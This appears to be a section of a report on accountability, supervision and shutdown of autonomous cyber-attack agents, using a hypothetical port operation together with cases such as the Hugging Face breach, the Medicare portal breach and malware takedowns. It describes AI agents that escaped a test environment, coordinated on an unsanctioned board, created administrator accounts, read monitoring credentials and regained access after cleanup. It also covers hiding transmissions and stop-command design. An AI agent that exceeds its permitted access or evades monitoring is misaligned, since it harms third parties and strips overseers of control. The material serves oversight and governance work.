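A state is responsible for what its agent does, even when no one approved the specific action. Nayak and colleagues explain that, under the law of state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. A military cyber command is a state organ, so its acts are attributed to the state whether a soldier or a program carries them out. Individual responsibility is harder to establish.

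Commanders are directly guilty of a war crime if they use software to commit it with intent or knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, point out that this rule works for stable, planned targets but works badly when the software picks its own targets in a changing environment, because the commander may have neither intended nor known what it would do. Taking a reckless risk isn't enough for guilt under International Criminal Court rules.

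Buchan and Tsagourias therefore turn to command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or repress their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor must show that the commander had authority over the subordinate, knew or should have known of the crime, and failed to act. They argue that autonomous software can count as a subordinate. Like a soldier, it makes some decisions of its own but works within a system of orders, training and supervision, although the commander controls it by technical rather than personal means.

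This proposal would give commanders a strong reason to care about tests and limits. If tests on the range had shown the port agent confusing the two servers, the commander "should have known" it might happen again. If the commander switched off the gateway when it could have prevented the mistake, that would be a failure to prevent. Written advice and test reports would become evidence, which would help investigators but may tempt a command to write less down.

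The comparison with a soldier has other problems. Most war crimes require intent, and it is hard to say what a program intends. A commander also cannot punish software, so "repressing" its crimes would have to mean withdrawing or correcting it. Many failures would fall outside criminal law. If the agent shut down the container bookings by mistake, it could seriously harm the city without anyone having committed a war crime. Such cases would have to be dealt with through discipline, compensation and political oversight.

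In all of these cases, a junior operator is easy to blame unfairly. An operator who had 90 seconds for each of 36 requests an hour was formally in the loop, but the people who set that workload had more control over the result. The authorisation should therefore name the person who decided which actions could run without approval and how many reviewers to provide.

### Governments and legislatures

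Autonomy can also move decisions away from the institutions that normally debate them. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, describes power shifting from legislatures to governments, from foreign and justice ministries to defence ministries, and from lawyers to engineers and operators.

Legislators may not know that an autonomous tool exists, or may not understand it. The US Congress struggled for months to see the classified policy on who approves offensive cyber operations. Even specialists can misunderstand complex technology. In 2013 the US Director of National Intelligence blamed breaches of court orders governing a surveillance programme partly on the complexity of the technology, which different parts of the National Security Agency understood differently.

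Legislators cannot debate a particular exchange once a tool is running. Deeks notes that US law, as of 2020, required the military to report certain cyber operations to the defence committees of Congress within 48 hours. The rule covered operations that took place outside existing hostilities and had a medium or high probability of retaliation, detection or side effects. At its assumed pace, the port agent could take 57,600 actions in 48 hours. The French government had three days to tell the National Assembly about an intervention abroad, and needed its consent only after four months.

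Oversight after an operation is also harder. Journalists cannot visit a network as they can a battlefield, and investigators may be unable to explain why a learned model acted as it did. Legislators would depend heavily on the government's own logs, so the quality of those logs is a constitutional matter as well as a technical one.

Deeks also sees an opportunity to involve the foreign ministry and its lawyers, because programmers have to settle many questions before an autonomous tool runs. In a fast-moving battle, there is rarely time to consult them. If an automatic response could start a conflict with another state, diplomats have a good claim to help write its rules. The armed forces would probably resist, and agreement between ministries would be slow, but the delay would come before deployment, when it would do the least harm.

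For legislatures, she recommends technical staff, training in machine learning, and laws that limit autonomous tools in advance. Nayak and colleagues go further and would require legislatures to authorise any autonomous cyber weapon that is permitted to attack civilian targets. A general law wouldn't let legislators judge events on a particular night at the port, but it could forbid whole classes of action, such as automatic responses that disrupt hospitals abroad.

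A US statute from 2018 already works partly in this way. It lets the military respond in foreign networks to systematic cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. An automatic system relying on this authority must first identify one of those four states as the attacker. Deeks warns that the list could encourage another state to disguise its attack as coming from one of the four and provoke a response against the wrong country.

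## Watching an operation, stopping it and cleaning up

Most of the port agent's actions need no separate approval, so the operator on watch has to notice if an action goes wrong, stop the agent and start repairing what it has done. This is hard even for a company with access to its agents' records. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI did not realise they were responsible until a week after the attack ended. It took nearly eight weeks to record that another agent had broken into an Australian government website.

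### What a supervisor needs

The operator needs a live record of the agent's actions, kept where the agent can't alter it. For software with the most authority, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel that can send data to the record but can't carry anything back. They also want the operator's screen to show which machines an action affects, what it will do to them and whether anyone can undo it. They count a dashboard as oversight only if a qualified person can understand an action and override it in time.

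Alarms should be tied to the scope rather than to unusual activity, which general security monitoring looks for, because much of an attacking agent's normal work is unusual. At the port, an alarm should sound if the agent tries to change any machine except the logistics server, if it scans a crane controller without permission, if the cranes stop, or if the record stops arriving. It should also sound when the gateway blocks an attempt, because the agent has gone outside its scope and may next try something the gateway allows.

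The operator must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. In a November 2026 alert on attackers' use of AI agents, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised organisations to name the staff who may contain an attack and to rehearse their response, MeriTalk reports. The article also cites research by the security firm Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Waking a superior for approval could easily take that long. Restarting the agent should require the commander's approval, because a needless restart could do more than delay the attack, as a needless stop would; it could interrupt a city's food supply.

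Drills measure how fast an operator can stop the agent in practice, but the average time can be short even when some stops take much longer. If 94 drills out of 100 take ten seconds and six take ten minutes, the average is about 45 seconds. Kang and colleagues instead use the 95th percentile, which is ten minutes in this example.

The stop command has to reach every copy of the software, and it should be an enforced limit, such as closing the gateway, in case the agent ignores instructions. Guidance from Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026) suggests live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt agents. Before launch, the command running the operation also needs a tested plan for restoring the port's systems and a list of people to tell if civilians lose a service.

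### The conflict between stealth and supervision

Each message that software sends from an enemy network gives defenders a chance to notice it. The US Army therefore wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to hide the few transmissions they have to make, according to Help Net Security. But a supervisor who receives fewer reports learns of mistakes later.

Suppose an agent inside the port's network takes 20 actions a minute for six hours, and each report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the agent.

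| Time between reports | Chance that a report gives the agent away | Average delay before the operator learns of a mistake | Actions during that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30% | 30 seconds | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 3.5% | 5 minutes | 100 |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 30 minutes | 600 |

Reporting every ten minutes is much stealthier than reporting every minute. Going from ten minutes to an hour reduces the risk of detection by only about three percentage points, but the agent may take 500 more actions before anyone hears of a mistake. The commander's best choice depends on how alert the defenders are. If they had a 1 in 50 chance of detecting the agent from each report, reports every ten minutes would expose it about half the time, and hourly reports about 11 per cent of the time.

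Designers can ease the conflict by giving the software a short permission to act, say 20 minutes, which lapses unless a new signal renews it. The software then stops if operators choose not to renew the permission or if the link fails, whereas with a fixed expiry date it would keep running until that date. The software can receive the signal without replying, which usually reveals less than transmitting would. A short permission limits how long a mistake can last, but it doesn't help anyone notice the mistake, and an operator who gets no reports has no good basis for deciding whether to renew the permission.

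An agent in a system cut off from outside networks cannot report or receive a renewal, so nobody can supervise it, even if its authorisation requires a human on the loop. Commanders should give such an agent only tasks they would accept with a human out of the loop.

The port operation avoids this problem because the operator can see every command as it passes through the gateway.

### The Hugging Face breach

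In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber security test left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

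Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were attacking it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

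OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. An internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop testing. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

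OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight. A better alarm would also have helped little if the people who received it had let the test continue, as staff did on 27 June.

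Under OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. However, OpenAI's goal is to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking something up, so an hour could pass before the pause. The port agent could take another 1,200 actions in that time. A cyber command should pause an attacking agent at once and investigate afterwards.

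Stopping all the models took longer than identifying them. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. OpenAI thus needed nine days to shut down every version on computers it controlled.

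The earlier clean-up had also missed material from the previous agents' activity. On 19 July agents built on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. A supervisor therefore shouldn't assume that a silent monitor is working and should send it test alarms at irregular intervals.

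Investigators also need to test their own tools in advance. The Record reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. The company had to find another model during the emergency.

Outsiders still depend on OpenAI for much of this history. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June, the first clean-up and the response after the attack, the parts a supervisor could learn most from.

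### The Medicare portal and the September training run

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not detect its intruder. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

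According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team reviewed past tests and training runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach in Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to a public address for security tips, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

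Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, but had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

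Hugging Face's notices show that giving partial information early can work. In its first notice, the company listed the access it had confirmed and said it was still assessing the effects on customers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the company later corrected its statements about how long the attack lasted and how other companies were involved. Kang and colleagues propose reports to an official registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days, which would leave room for such corrections. Under that schedule, officials would have heard about the Medicare breach by 13 August.

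The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The review recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although some headlines announced mandatory reporting of AI breaches. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't compare them with OpenAI's account.

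A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when apparently nobody knew of the breach. Late notices are also common outside the AI industry. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them.

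Recovery from the Medicare breach was fairly simple because the government could give up the portal more easily than a port could give up its booking system. The government shut the portal permanently and began moving its public data to another official site, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*.

OpenAI went public within five days of an incident on 20 September, compared with the 83 days that passed before the Medicare email. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had contacted an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access, and that the company stopped the run. By 25 September OpenAI had also said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. This case was easier to handle, though, because the company could stop the run on its own computers.

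### Stop commands on other people's computers

Operators can switch off software on their own servers, but once it has spread to other people's computers, they need a signal that it still responds to. The WannaCry ransomware had one, though its makers apparently did not intend it as a safeguard. On 12 May 2017, as the worm was encrypting files around the world, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address for about $11 to track infections. The worm quit whenever it got a reply from it, so he had stopped most of the damage by accident.

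The stop came too late for many victims. WannaCry had already disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and the signal couldn't decrypt their files. Other people soon released altered versions that checked a different address or none. Infected computers that couldn't reach the original address were also still at risk, because the worm carried on if it got no response. A safer design would stop unless it received permission to continue.

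Police forces have since removed malware deliberately, in operations against Emotet, the KV botnet and PlugX. Emotet was criminal software that installed other malware on victims' computers. Chinese state hackers used the KV botnet, a network of hijacked home and small-office routers, to hide their attacks on American infrastructure. PlugX was a spying tool, one version of which spread through USB drives. The figures for the KV and PlugX operations come mainly from the US Justice Department's announcements of January 2024 and January 2025.

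| | Emotet | KV botnet | PlugX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | About 1.6 million apparent infections worldwide; not a count of removals | Hundreds of routers in the United States | About 4,258 computers and networks in the United States |
| Testing | Outside researchers examined the removal file before it took effect | The FBI tested the commands on the relevant router models | The FBI tested a deletion command that French partners had identified |
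| Limits on the command | It disabled Emotet only, on a set date | It deleted the malware and temporarily blocked its control traffic; collected no content | It deleted PlugX only; collected no content |
| Legal authority | German police acted under criminal procedure law | A federal court in Texas authorised the operation | A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025 |
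| Notice to owners | Through national authorities, internet providers and a website where people could check their email addresses | From the FBI or through internet providers | Through internet providers |
| What remained | Other malware that Emotet had installed | Old routers that hackers could infect again | Infected USB drives and computers that the command couldn't reach |

German police distributed the Emotet removal file in January 2021 but set it to act on 25 April. The delay gave administrators time to look for other malware before they lost the clearest sign of infection. The security firm Malwarebytes found that one step in the removal, moving Emotet's own program file, didn't work. The removal still disabled Emotet, but the fault shows why even a simple command needs testing. Criminals rebuilt the Emotet network in November 2021.

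The KV operation was easy to undo because restarting a router cancelled the FBI's block. This protected owners from a lasting mistake, but a restarted router was open to reinfection unless its owner took further steps. Many of these routers were so old that their makers no longer supplied security updates.

A malware removal operation can miss many infected machines. According to the FBI, at least 45,000 US internet addresses had contacted the PlugX control server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of machines the FBI cleaned. The difference overstates how many machines the FBI missed, because one computer can use several addresses over time and some owners may have removed the malware themselves.

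Judges can limit which machines the police access, what they do there and for how long. Since 2016, US federal rules have allowed one judge to authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more court districts. But the judge relies on the FBI's description of its tests, and the FBI also supplies the statement that the commands did no harm. A cyber command acting abroad usually has no court to ask. The headquarters above it could do part of the same check by approving the exact removal command before launch.

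### From fixed commands to AI agents

These were fixed commands sent to fixed programs, so engineers could study the malware, list its traces and test the command on the same kinds of machine. AI agents may leave different traces on each machine, such as a new account on one and a changed setting on another. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to find and remove accounts, stored files and running programs that its agents had created. Whoever cleans up after an agent therefore needs a full log of its changes.

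Stopping an agent can be easier than stopping Emotet when every copy depends on one model on the operators' servers. Switching off that model prevents all the copies from choosing new steps, but it doesn't stop ordinary programs they have already started or close accounts they have created. If each copy carries its own model, the operators have no central switch and face the same problem as with Emotet.

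Even a stop command that reaches most copies may not be enough. If each of ten copies has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the command, independently of the others, the chance that all ten receive it is only 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). Copies that miss the command can also keep spreading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 active copies miss it and each copy makes an average of 1.2 more. If a round of copying takes ten minutes, the 17th round alone would produce more than 1,000 new copies, less than three hours after the command. Software that copies itself should therefore need new permission for each round, so that copies the operators can't reach stop spreading.

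The operators also have to keep outsiders from misusing the controls. Anyone could have registered WannaCry's address, and an enemy who learned a military agent's stop signal could end its mission. Requiring a digital signature on the stop signal would prevent this, but operators who lost the key might then be unable to stop the agent. Designers should accept some risk of false stops and put the strictest checks on commands to restart the agent or change its target.

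### After an alarm at the port

Suppose the agent pauses the loading service at 3 a.m., with the commander's approval, and the cranes stop four minutes later. The dockers may be taking a break, but the operator should act without waiting to confirm that.

| Time | Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 3:04 | Block the agent's commands and restart the loading service | The gateway, automatically |
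| 3:05 | Confirm the block and switch off the model through a separate control | The operator |
| 3:06 | Lock the log; call the engineer, the commander and the legal adviser | The operator |
| 3:10 | Check that the service is running and the cranes are moving | The engineer |
| 3:15 | If not, use the rehearsed recovery plan or send the port instructions | The commander, on the engineer's advice |
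| 3:30 | List every change the agent made and compare it with the scope | The engineer and the operator |
| Before 7:00 | Remove the temporary files listed in the log and check that they are gone | The engineer |
| Within 24 hours | Send a first report to the next headquarters, marking what is still uncertain | The commander |

The operator must keep the connection to the port open until the engineer has checked the restart. Cutting it at 3:05 would stop the agent but could leave the cranes idle. The commander should approve the recovery plan before launch, because a hurried repair on an unfamiliar network could do more damage.

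If the connection drops at 3:04, the gateway can't restart anything for up to twenty minutes, so the pause should lapse unless the gateway renews it every five minutes. This would require a small fixed timer on the logistics server, which the authorisation already allows the agent to change. The earlier tests would have to permit this one change while the link is down. Each dropped connection would then give the enemy its loading service back for a while, but the city wouldn't have to wait for the command to reconnect.

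If the cranes don't recover, the people running the port need to know which service failed, when, and how to restart it. The command could pass this on through a neutral state or a humanitarian organisation without explaining how the agent got in. The message would probably reveal who was responsible, so the commander and the legal adviser should agree before launch how much civilian disruption would require sending it. Because medicine is waiting on the dock, it is better to send only the confirmed facts at first than to wait until the next day to send a complete message.

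The agent should not return to the port that night, even if the cranes start again within minutes. The engineers must first find out why the cranes stopped, add the missing connection to the cyber range and repeat the tests. The next headquarters can then decide whether the server is still worth attacking.
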